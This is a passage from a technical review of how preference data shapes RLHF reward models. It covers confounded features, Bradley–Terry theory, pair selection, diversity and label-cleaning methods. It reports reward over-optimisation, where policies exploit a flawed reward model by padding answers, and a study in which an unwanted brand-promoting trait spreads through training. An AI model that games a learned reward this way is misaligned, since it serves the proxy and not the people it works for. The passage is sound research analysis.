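| Answer | True reward | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct, short) | 2 | 0.5 |
| B (correct, long) | 1 | 1 |
| C (wrong, short) | 0 | 0 |
| D (wrong, long) | −1 | 0.5 |

The reward model now ranks the padded answer above the concise one and gives the long wrong answer the same score as the short correct one. Annotators who like length would produce a similar result, but these annotators dislike padding. On held-out comparisons of B with C, the model matches 73% of the labels, the same share as the true rewards would. A million more labels on the same pair would not change the ranking. Starting from a policy that gives each answer a quarter of the time, the optimal policy for this reward model at a drift penalty of λ = 0.1 gives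 B 99% of the time, when it should almost always give A.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested a milder version with answers from UltraFeedback, which are rated separately for truthfulness and instruction-following. They calculated every label from a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, so no label was mistaken. Then they varied the correlation between the two ratings in the training pairs.

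As the correlation in the training pairs rose from zero to 0.9, accuracy fell only slightly on new pairs with the same correlation as the training pairs, from 69.3% to 67.6%. It fell more on pairs where the two ratings were negatively correlated, from 64.5% to 57.8%. At a training correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole, accuracy was 67.8% on the first set and 59.7% on the second. Reward models trained at zero correlation also did worse on the negatively correlated pairs, so the training correlation explains only part of the gap between the two sets of pairs.

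Researchers knew of the problem before chatbots made RLHF widely known. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found that irrelevant features can lead a reward model to learn the wrong reward from comparisons. Optimising that reward then pushed the policy into situations unlike the training data, where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low.

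### What Bradley–Terry training recovers

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what a reward model trained with the standard loss learns from any set of comparisons, including ones that do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula. They prove that the loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between how often annotators prefer one answer to another and how often the reward model predicts they will. Each pair of answers is weighted by how often it appears in the data.

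If some set of scores reproduces every observed win rate, training with enough data will therefore find such scores. This holds only for the pairs that annotators compared, so it did not ensure a correct ranking of A and B above. If no set of scores fits every win rate, training finds an approximate fit that gives the most weight to the pairs compared most often.

In the previous section's cycle, two-thirds of people prefer answer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. The reward model scores the three answers equally only if annotators compare all three pairs equally often. If 80% of the comparisons are between X and Y, and each of the other two pairs makes up 10%, the model scores X 0.56 higher than Y, with Z halfway between. It then ranks Z above Y, although most people prefer Y to Z. If the developer had instead collected mostly comparisons between Y and Z, the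 model would have ranked Y first.

Pukdee and colleagues checked this account with simulated choices. When the choices broke the formula, the reward model converged on the scores their theory predicts. But after 131,072 comparisons, its predicted win rates were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 when the choices followed the formula.

A reward model can always fit the preference data if the chosen and rejected answers to each prompt are statistically independent, as they would be if a developer drew the chosen answers from one source and the rejected ones from another. An answer's score is then the natural logarithm of the ratio between its frequency among the chosen answers and its frequency among the rejected ones, so an answer twice as common among the chosen scores 0.69.

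### Margin and connectivity

A reward model ranks two answers correctly if its error in estimating the gap between them is smaller than the gap itself. Correct ranking therefore depends on the size of the true gaps, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin, and on how accurately the comparisons let the model estimate them. That accuracy depends on connectivity, or how well the compared pairs link the answers that the model must later tell apart.

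Connectivity is the smallest value that a certain ratio can take across any two possible sets of scores. The numerator is the average squared difference between the gaps the two sets give for the compared pairs. The denominator is the variance, across the test answers, of the difference between their scores. Connectivity is zero when two sets of scores agree on the gap in every compared pair but disagree about the test answers, as the true and learned scores did above.

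With high probability, the accuracy of the trained reward model satisfies this inequality for every positive k:

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k) − D × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

D is a constant, and the complexity term is larger for more flexible reward models and smaller with more labels. With a smaller k, more pairs count as far enough apart, but the amount subtracted is also larger.

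The next table applies the definition to the four-answer example, with all four answers equally common in the test. The last two columns give the standard error of each weight after 1,000 labels.

| Comparisons | Connectivity | Error in weight on correctness | Error in weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B against C | 0 | No limit | No limit |
| 95% B against C, 5% A against B | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
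| Half B against C, half A against B | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| All six pairs equally often | 2.67 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Adding a few comparisons of A with B removes the confounding in principle, but the developer needs ten times as many labels to learn the weight on length as precisely as with an even mix. Comparing all six pairs raises connectivity much further but improves the estimates only slightly. Some of the labels then go to pairs such as A and D, where the outcome is nearly certain, so each label is less informative.

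In simulations with 16 artificial items, Pukdee and colleagues varied whether the rejected answers were very poor or nearly as good as the chosen ones. Both extremes lowered connectivity. Accuracy was reliably low when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Choosing comparisons to raise connectivity helped only when the true gaps between answers were large enough to learn.

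Researchers trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback pairs. PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety, HH-RLHF partly does, and SHP contains human preferences between answers to questions posted online.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
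| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF have large margins but few comparisons that resemble the general requests in the test. SHP has the best connectivity but the smallest margin. UltraFeedback does well on both.

This explanation fits, but four datasets are too few to establish it. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF, yet the reward model trained on it was no less accurate. UltraFeedback had the advantage of being tested on similar data. The datasets also differ in who labelled them, and a Skywork reward model supplied the labels for the test, so some of the differences in accuracy may come from the labels rather than from which answers were compared.

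### Close pairs and easy pairs

The Bradley–Terry formula gives developers a reason to compare answers of similar quality. If the better answer wins with probability p, a label's information about the gap between the two answers' scores is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the scores are equal and 0.045 when they differ by 3, so measuring a gap of 3 with the same precision takes more than five times as many labels.

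Annotators also make more mistakes on close pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that labels can become noisy and expensive when the paired answers are too similar.

Experiments so far mostly favour pairs with larger gaps. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) generated answers to each prompt with 30 language models, chose two by various methods, and had an AI judge label them. It then used each resulting dataset to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the gain over the starting model in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for the policy and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

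| Pair chosen for labelling | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers at random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| One likely best and one likely worst answer | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| The same large and small model every time | 13.7 | 10.0 |

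Melikidze and colleagues explain that comparing two strong answers gives a weak training signal, and that the signal is clearer when the answers differ widely in quality. Random pairs worked poorly for training the policy but fairly well for training the reward model. They take this as a sign that reward models benefit more from variety than policies do.

The last method always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumes the larger model's answer is better. It produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model. The researchers attribute this to a lack of diversity. The comparisons are also confounded, because any phrasing habit that distinguishes the large model from the small one also distinguishes the answers labeled better from those labeled worse.

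*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, by Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), reports a similar benefit for human labels. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, used it to estimate the gap in every pair, and trained again on the pairs with the largest gaps. GPT-4 then compared the resulting policies' answers with the dataset's chosen answers. A Llama-2 policy won 90% of the time when they kept 60% of the pairs, and won 80% of the time when they kept them all. These are the best results from several cut-offs, and performance generally fell when they kept less than half of the data.

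Some of this gain may come from removing bad labels. GPT-4 agreed with fewer than half of the recorded labels in the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, compared with 83% in the fifth with the largest. Lin and colleagues also found that their filtered reward models predicted the winner with more confidence but were about as accurate as before, as one would expect if dropping close pairs exaggerates the gaps.

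Easy pairs can be confounded too, because a very good answer usually beats a very bad one in several ways. If annotators compare only A with D, the weight on correctness minus the weight on length must be 3, and the smallest weights that fit are 1.5 and −1.5. With these weights, the reward model correctly puts A first and D last, but it gives B and C the same score. Once a policy has learned to avoid terrible answers, the reward model has to rank middling ones like B and C, so a developer who starts with easy pairs should add closer ones as the policy improves.

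### Answers from an older or different model

Over-optimisation gets worse as training moves the policy's answers away from the ones annotators compared. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited labels on the old answers may not solve this. A reward model that cannot represent people's preferences exactly can only approximate them, and the best approximation for the old answers is generally not the best for the new ones.

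The direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, but every round costs money and time. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain the reward model on the old comparisons and give each one a weight:

weight = [new(chosen) × new(rejected)] / [old(chosen) × old(rejected)]

Here new and old are the probabilities that the current and original policies would write each answer. A comparison counts nine times as much if the current policy is three times as likely as the original to write each answer, and one-ninth as much if it is a third as likely. In tests on summaries and chatbot answers, this weighting produced better policies than standard RLHF and DPO without any new labels.

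Reweighting becomes less reliable as the policy moves further from the one that produced the old data, because a few comparisons dominate the loss. It also cannot supply missing comparisons. If the old data only compare B with C, no choice of weights can separate correctness from length.

Fresh answers from the current policy are not always the best choice either. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that Zephyr-7B improved when trained with DPO on comparisons between answers from a quite different model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One reason to use another model is that the policy's own answers may vary too little. If a policy pads everything it writes, annotators see only the padded answers, B and D. Their labels can teach the reward model that correctness is worth 2 but contain no information about length, so the reward model would score A and B equally.

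### Answers that are too alike

Annotators cannot express a preference for a kind of answer they never see. If someone writes to a chatbot about a bereavement and would like a religious reply, their choice between two secular replies will not record that preference. The problem arises before different people's preferences are combined, so giving each person their own reward model would not solve it.

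Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how much of the range of people's preferences language models' ordinary answers cover. They surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using answers selected to express different values. One scale ran from traditional to secular values, and another from security to self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both. The English answers of all 21 language models fell almost entirely at the secular and self-expressive ends, a range that covered only 41% of people's preference scores.

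Sampling more answers in the usual way added little variety. A set of four contained at least one answer with traditional values only 15% of the time, and one that emphasised security 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably help. But when the researchers asked one model to write four answers together that represented diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

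One experiment tested how the choice of answers affects training, using prompts from PRISM and an AI judge that labelled answers according to a chosen value. With ordinary answers, even from 21 different models, training hardly moved the policy towards that value, and its win rate against the original model stayed near 50%. With answers that one model had written to be diverse, fine-tuning methods reached win rates of about 70–90%. The judge also graded the results, so these win rates may overstate the change that people would notice. But every condition used the same judge, so the choice of answers probably caused the difference.

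Zhang and colleagues then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds are not in English. At the start of each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately varied answers and one ordinary answer from a Llama model. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where annotators disagree.

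Deliberate diversity also has drawbacks. A policy may rarely produce such answers unprompted, so the reward model may learn less from comparing them about the policy's ordinary output. Asking for different values may also change an answer's length or quality, which could create a new confounder. A developer also has to decide which differences to ask for, and the researchers acknowledge that the two scales in the survey do not cover everything people care about.

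### Prompts that users write themselves

When annotators write their own prompts, different kinds of people may judge answers on different subjects. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and are happier with technical language in the answers.

Suppose experts prefer a technical answer by 1.5 points of reward and everyone else prefers a plain one by the same amount. If annotators judge answers to their own prompts and experts write 90% of the medical ones, annotators will choose the technical answer in 75% of the medical comparisons, and the reward model will score it 1.12 higher. Someone without medical training who later asks a medical question will get an answer suited to experts. If the prompts had been assigned to annotators at random, and only 10% of annotators were experts, the reward model would have scored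 the plain answer 1.12 higher.

HH-RLHF has a similar problem, because its helpfulness and harmlessness parts use different prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with artificial labels for both goals on every prompt. They gave the reward models the applicable goal as an input and varied how closely the goals matched the type of prompt. When the match was perfect, the models were just under 55% accurate on the opposite combinations, such as helpfulness on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Mixing the combinations raised this accuracy.

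Changing the network also helped once the training data contained some examples of both combinations. One version had a separate output for each goal, and another also penalised the network for keeping information that revealed which goal applied. Both versions require the developer to know each annotator's goal, which ordinary chat data seldom include.

Assigning prompts to annotators at random avoids the confounding, but people's own prompts better represent what they want from a chatbot. An annotator may also have little idea what a good answer to a stranger's question would be. Community Alignment has both kinds: some opening prompts were fixed in advance, and annotators wrote the others. The fixed prompts let a developer check whether people who ask different questions also judge the same answers differently.

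### When the model in training supplies the answers

In a policy's own answers, quality can be correlated with an unwanted trait, and sampling more answers from the same policy will not fix this. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained language models whose better answers also tended to have such a trait, for example promoting a brand. Annotators preferred these answers for their quality, but a preference label does not record the reason for a choice, so the reward model learned to favour the trait as well. Both reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection then made the trait more common.

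The trait also spread with outside reward models that did not favour it, because the best answers available still tended to have it. It did not spread when answers with and without the trait were about equally good. Existing remedies, including repeated rounds of collection with fresh answers, did not fully remove the trait without lowering quality.

The experiments by Hahm and colleagues show a weakness of relying only on the current policy's answers. They do not show how often the trait is linked to quality in ordinary training, because the researchers built that link into their models. Adding good answers without the trait, written by people or another model, would at least let annotators compare good answers with and without it.

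### Active selection

Active selection uses a model to choose which pairs annotators label next. In the four-answer example, several reward models trained only on B against C would make similar predictions for that pair but might make different ones for A against B. Choosing the pair where their predictions differ most would find the comparison missing from the data.

The evidence that this saves labels is mixed. Melikidze and colleagues found that policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 actively selected pairs with large gaps did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the original UltraFeedback dataset. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome, the method closest to the idea above, improved the reward model by 1.9 points over random choice, just under the 2 points the researchers treat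 as meaningful.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent benefit from active selection when all the answers came from the current policy. Their method picked the prompts the policy was least certain about, then the pairs of answers with the largest estimated gaps. It took about 20 times as long per round as random selection and did not reliably improve win rates, but it did prevent some failed training runs. With one small model, random selection lowered scores on general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, with large differences between runs, while active selection left them almost unchanged.

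The supply of answers may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Answers from thirty models vary widely in quality, which leaves a selection method plenty to choose from, whereas one policy's answers may be so similar that any pair is about as useful as another. Oh and colleagues also tested only one selection method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Both studies used AI labels, which cost little. When human labels cost a dollar or more each, a method that did save tens of thousands of them would justify a lot of computation.

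A reward model trained on selected pairs also needs to be tested on answers that aren't in its training data. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) has the reward model choose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two other reward models grade its choices. This test is closer to how a developer would use the scores than a test on more pairs of the same kind.

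### Editing one feature at a time

A developer who suspects that two features are confounded can create the missing comparison by editing an answer. Padding A turns it into B, and comparing the two shows directly that length has a weight of −1. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend such controlled changes over passive collection, because better network designs can only partly make up for missing comparisons.

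It is hard to change only one thing about an answer, because a language model asked to make it more accurate may also make it longer or more formal. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) therefore combines edited pairs with pairs labelled as ties. To make a tie, it takes two answers to one question and attaches them to an unrelated question, which neither answers. If the reward model scores the one with bullet points higher, training on the tie reduces the difference. The model learns not to reward bullet points in an irrelevant answer, but the tie does not show how much they should count in a relevant one.

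Edited pairs may also not fit the Bradley–Terry model, which the scores assume. Pukdee and colleagues warn that this can happen when the chosen answer is an edited version of the rejected one, because the two are then not independent. Independence guarantees that the model fits, but it isn't necessary. Edited pairs still fit if people choose between the two versions according to the model's formula.

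The risk is greater when a developer records every edit as an improvement without asking anyone to compare the versions. The edited answer then wins every time, and no finite reward gap matches a win rate of 100%. Different editing rules can also contradict each other. If one rule shortens long answers and another adds detail to short ones, the data can show the short version of an answer beating the long one and the long version beating the short one.

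Edited pairs also need ordinary comparisons alongside them. If annotators compare each answer only with a longer or shorter version of itself, no comparison links a correct answer with a wrong one. The reward model would then learn how much people dislike padding but not how much they value a correct answer.

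## Finding and repairing corrupted data after collection

Preference labels rarely come with a record of who made each choice or how sure they were, so random slips, shortcuts, missed errors and differences of taste look alike in a finished dataset. Every repair method has to assume something about the labeling errors, and a wrong assumption can make the reward model worse.

### An audit of Anthropic's dataset

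*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the labels in HH-RLHF with the scores of eight highly ranked reward models. All eight scored the rejected answer higher in 7.1% of pairs, and most of them did so in another 18.7%.

People then judged samples of the pairs again, and could also call both answers good or both bad. Yeh and colleagues used these judgements to identify six sources of unreliability. The shares in the table come from three separate groups of pairs, so they do not add up to 100% or describe the whole dataset.

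| Source | Share of the group examined | Closest kind of corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 64% where all eight models and most new annotators opposed the label | Inconsistency, tiredness or a shortcut cue |
| Subjective question or missing context | 28% where new annotators disagreed | Merged disagreement |
| Different criteria | 29% where new annotators disagreed, 25% where they called both answers bad | Merged disagreement |
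| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 37% where new annotators disagreed | Merged disagreement, or inconsistency on close pairs |
| Both answers harmful | 39% where new annotators called both answers bad | Selection of pairs, then a forced choice |
| Both answers false or irrelevant | 36% where new annotators called both answers bad | Selection of pairs, then a forced choice |

In one mislabelled pair, a user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for other activities. The chosen answer kept talking about board games, while the rejected one suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. All eight models ranked the rejected answer higher in at most 7.1% of the dataset's pairs, and 64% of those pairs were clear mistakes like this one, so these mistakes make up less than 5% of the dataset. The label does not show whether the annotator misclicked, was tired or skimmed the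 answers.

An audit of this kind misses any fault that the models and the new annotators share with the original annotators. If nobody notices a false medical claim, or everyone likes padding, the label looks sound. The audit also cannot reveal comparisons that the developer never collected.

### Reward models as the test of a label

The audit assumes that a label is suspect if other reward models disagree with it. This has some support, because the new annotators often preferred the rejected answer where all eight models scored it higher. But reward models can also disagree with uncorrupted labels.

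Honest annotators sometimes choose the answer with the lower true reward. In the four-answer example, even a committee that knew the true rewards would disagree with 18% of the labels across the six pairs. If the developer reversed or removed all of those labels, the better answer would win every remaining comparison, and no finite reward gap would fit the data.

The models in the committee may also share a bias. If each of eight models independently disagreed with a quarter of labels, all eight would disagree with the same label about once in 65,000 pairs. In HH-RLHF, this happened about once in 14 pairs. Real mistakes in the labels could explain this overlap, but so could similar training data or a shared bias toward long answers.

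Suppose answers A and B are both correct, but A is short and B is padded. Annotators rightly prefer A 73% of the time, but every committee member gives long answers a bonus of 1.5 and so scores B higher by 0.5. The developer would reverse or remove every vote for A. B would then win every comparison left in the data, although the original labels were fine.

Estimates of how many HH-RLHF labels are wrong also vary more than thirtyfold. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues flagged 1.2% of them in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024), using a method described below. An automatic check in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) flagged 39%. The eight-model audit and Wu's estimate of 10–15% fall in between.

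The check behind the 39% covered 321,600 examples, exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs, so it apparently judged each answer as good or bad on its own. That may partly explain why the figure is high. A chosen answer can be poor and still better than the alternative, so judging answers separately would make many correct labels look wrong.

Statistical tests can show that a dataset is corrupted without identifying the bad labels. Wu found that such tests could detect added flips in HH-RLHF even at a rate of 10%, but the tests required several trained reward models or a version of the data known to be clean, which developers seldom have.

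### Removing or reversing suspect labels

Yeh and colleagues base a cleaning rule on their audit. They reverse a label if all eight models disagree with it. In the harmlessness part of the dataset, they remove pairs where most models disagree with the label, because both answers in those pairs are often bad. They keep everything else, including many contested pairs.

GPT-4o compared two Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters on 100 prompts, one trained by DPO on the cleaned data and the other on the original data. The model trained on the cleaned data won or tied on 77% of the prompts. With three other training methods, the rate was 71–73%. Because these rates include ties, two equally good models would also score above 50%.

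The cleaned data also seemed easier to learn, since the model trained on it predicted 83% of test labels, compared with 72% for the model trained on the original data. But each model was tested on labels from its own dataset, so some of the increase may come from removing or reversing the test labels that were hardest to predict.

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, this time with a committee of six reward models. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave the trained policies' answers. Scores are comparable only within a column.

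| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Reverse if all six models disagree | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Remove if all six models disagree | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Reverse if most models disagree | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove if most models disagree | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Remove if GPT-4o disagrees | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
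| Keep 6,000 complex prompts, whatever their labels | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the best score on every dataset. Reversing labels helped on HH-RLHF but lowered the score on the other three, even when all six models agreed that the label was wrong. Yeh and Li looked at 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Reversing the label does not help when neither answer is worth learning from, and some of the flagged labels were correct.

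A better policy after cleaning does not prove that the removed labels were wrong. Keeping only complex prompts raised the score on three datasets, and that method does not use the labels.

The PKU-SafeRLHF column is also puzzling because removing the pairs whose labels all six models contradicted roughly halved the score, while removing those pairs and many more raised it well above the starting point. Variation between training runs may explain part of this. The final scores also come from a reward model, which could have the same biases as the committee. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without known correct labels they cannot measure how many good labels each method discards.

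Cleaning by committee works best on slips and careless guesses, provided the committee's errors are unrelated to the annotators'. That assumption fails when both rely on the same shortcut cues or miss the same hidden errors. On contested pairs, a committee that matches the majority removes the minority's labels. Deleting pairs cannot supply missing comparisons, and it may remove the few that linked two kinds of answer.

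A developer could use the committee to decide which labels people should recheck, as Yeh and colleagues suggest. Rechecking the 7.1% of HH-RLHF pairs whose labels conflicted with all eight models would take about 11,400 judgements and cost at least $11,000 at a dollar each. New annotators can keep an honest minority choice that an automatic rule would reverse.

Pan and colleagues avoid an outside committee by comparing each rating with the ratings of similar texts. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches the reward model's predictions to a set fraction of the data and leaves out the examples that fit worst. It assumes that similar answers deserve similar ratings. This can expose an isolated mistake, but a shortcut that affects thousands of similar answers looks consistent. The method can also leave out a minority's preference because it looks like an error.

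### Correcting for a known flip rate

A flip-corrected loss keeps every label and adjusts the training instead. It assumes that a known fraction e of labels flipped at random:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss(recorded label) − e × loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose e, the probability that a label is flipped, is 0.2 and the reward model currently scores the better answer 1 point higher. The ordinary loss is 0.31 if the label favours that answer and 1.31 if it favours the other. The corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. If careful judgement would favour the better answer, the recorded label does so 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss on an unflipped label.

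With enough data, this correction reverses the shrinkage in the score gap that random flips cause. When the true gap is 2 and the flip rate e is 0.2, the better answer wins 73% of recorded comparisons, and the corrected loss recovers the original 88% and the gap of 2. But the result depends heavily on the flip rate the developer assumes. At an assumed 10%, the learned gap is only 1.30. At an assumed 30%, the corrected win rate is 107%, which is impossible, and training pushes the two scores apart without limit.

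The method fails when tired annotators are more careless on some subjects than on others. In the earlier example, annotators were careful on coding prompts and guessed on 60% of medical ones, which is equivalent to flip rates of zero and 30%. Correcting both at the average rate of 15% would produce a gap of 0.93 on medical prompts, less than half the true gap of 2, while the gap on coding prompts would grow without limit.

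Shortcut cues cause a worse failure, because the correction widens the lead of whichever answer is already ahead. If annotators' preference for longer answers makes B beat A in 62% of comparisons, the ordinary reward model scores B higher by 0.5. Correcting for a 20% flip rate when no labels were flipped raises this gap to 0.87. Hidden errors and contested pairs cause the same problem if they have already put the worse answer ahead.

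In Yeh and Li's comparison, rDPO, a noise-robust version of DPO that uses this kind of correction, scored below ordinary DPO on all four uncleaned datasets. On HH-RLHF, rDPO scored 4.24 and DPO scored 6.00. A poorly chosen flip rate or other training settings could explain the difference, but the result gives little reason to use the correction without a good estimate of e.

### Correcting individual labels

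Bukharin and colleagues assume instead that a few labels are badly wrong and the rest follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Their method, R³M, gives every label its own correction δ:

chance of the recorded choice = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ)

A positive δ explains a surprising choice without changing the scores of the two answers. To stop the model from explaining every label this way, training adds a penalty of λ times the size of each δ. The best correction has a simple formula:

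δ = the larger of 0 and log(1/λ − 1) − (r(chosen) − r(rejected))

R³M in effect limits how strongly any single label can push the scores. With λ = 0.5, the logarithm is zero, so R³M corrects only labels that contradict the current scores. If the chosen answer scores 3 points lower than the rejected one, the correction δ is 3, and the label pushes the two scores with a strength of 0.5 instead of 0.95.

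The limit also applies to honest choices. Suppose there are no errors and A beats B in 73% of comparisons, so the true gap is 1. With λ = 0.5, R³M weakens the honest votes for B and learns a gap of about 1.5. A true gap of 2 with 20% of labels flipped produces almost the same win rate, and R³M again learns about 1.5. Nobody can tell from the labels alone which case is real.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that R³M can recover the true rewards if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. A fixed number of bad labels meets this condition, but the condition fails if annotators flip 10% of labels however many the developer collects. Tiredness, shortcut cues, hidden errors and merged disagreement also usually affect a steady share of labels, so the proof usually doesn't cover them. R³M also cannot distinguish a rare mistake from a rare preference, and it does not address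 comparisons missing from the data.

In simulated tests, R³M did better than standard training in 26 of 27 combinations of robot task, type of error and error rate. The gains were often small compared with the variation between runs. When the researchers flipped the labels on the clearest quarter of comparisons, policies trained with R³M achieved only 16–26% of the return possible with the true reward, compared with 8–21% for standard training.

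R³M was also applied to DPO on two datasets with no added errors. With Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge, the win rate against the starting model's answers rose from 59.9% to 64.1% on HH-RLHF and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries of Reddit posts. R³M corrected 1.2% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 10.8% in the Reddit dataset. Claude agreed less often with the labels that R³M corrected, which is some evidence that those labels were worse, though Claude may have its own biases.

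Using one DPO model to filter the data and then training a second did about as well as R³M on the summaries, with a win rate of 62.6%. But it took twice the computation and did worse than ordinary DPO on HH-RLHF.

### Using a small trusted set

All of these methods use the corrupted data or other models to estimate which labels are wrong. A developer can instead pay for a small set of more carefully made labels and use it to measure the errors in the rest.

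Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, do this for ratings that call a single answer good or bad. A small network estimates two error rates for each example: the chance μ that a good answer gets a bad rating, and the chance ν that a bad answer gets a good one. It then estimates the true rating:

estimated rating = (recorded rating − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

For example, suppose 60% of a group of answers are good, μ is 0.2 and ν is 0.1. Annotators will call 52% of the answers good (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1), and the formula recovers the original 60% from (0.52 − 0.1)/0.7. The network adjusts its estimates of μ and ν until the estimated ratings match the trusted ratings of similar texts. The reward model then trains with a flip-corrected loss that uses those error rates.

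Pan and colleagues kept 5% of each dataset as the trusted set and added simulated errors to the rest. They scored the reward models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average rating. On HelpSteer, R² was −0.19 with ordinary training, 0.10 with a single flip rate for all examples, and 0.34 with separate rates. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 0.38, 0.42 and 0.48. SelectiveRM, which uses no trusted set, reached 0.29 on HelpSteer and 0.46 on UltraFeedback.

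CleanRM also led to better policies. Pan and colleagues used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. On HarmBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests, the Qwen model scored 0.79 when the reward model was trained with CleanRM and 0.67 when it was trained the ordinary way.

The simulation suited CleanRM because the chance of an error depended on the example's content, and CleanRM estimates that chance from the content. The "clean" ratings were the datasets' original ratings, so any errors already in them were treated as correct. CleanRM does not yet work on pairs, and Pan and colleagues leave that to future research.

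*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a trusted set to correct machine labels. The machine labels a large number of pairs, and people also label a few of them. Suppose the machine picks the longer answer in 80% of 10,000 pairs. On the 100 pairs that people also judge, the machine picks the longer answer 80% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time. Subtracting this 20-point difference from the machine's rate on the whole set gives an estimate that people would pick the longer answer in 60% of the 10,000 pairs.

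A sample of 100 pairs measures that difference only roughly, so a full correction can add more error than it removes. ABC-Align therefore applies only a fraction a of it. When the machine has labelled a very large number of pairs, the best fraction is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the machine's bias, n is the number of human labels, and S is the variation in human labels that the machine's labels cannot predict. If S is 0.2 and n is 100, a full correction has a typical error of about 4.5 percentage points. The best fraction is 0.95 when the machine's bias is 20 points, but only 0.17 when it is 2 points. With 1,000 human labels, it would be 0.67 for the smaller bias. ABC-Align applies the same reasoning to each training step, using the change in the reward model that each set of labels calls for.

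Frankel and colleagues tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter reward model, treating a public dataset's own labels as the trusted human ones. With trusted labels for 1% of pairs and 20% of the machine's labels flipped at random, the method reached 77% pairwise accuracy, compared with 64% for training on the trusted labels alone and 70% for an earlier method that always applied the full correction.

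A second test used real reward models as the machine, with trusted labels for 5% of pairs. The reward models' preferences differed from people's mainly on length and formatting.

| Machine supplying the labels | Agreement with people | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
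| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

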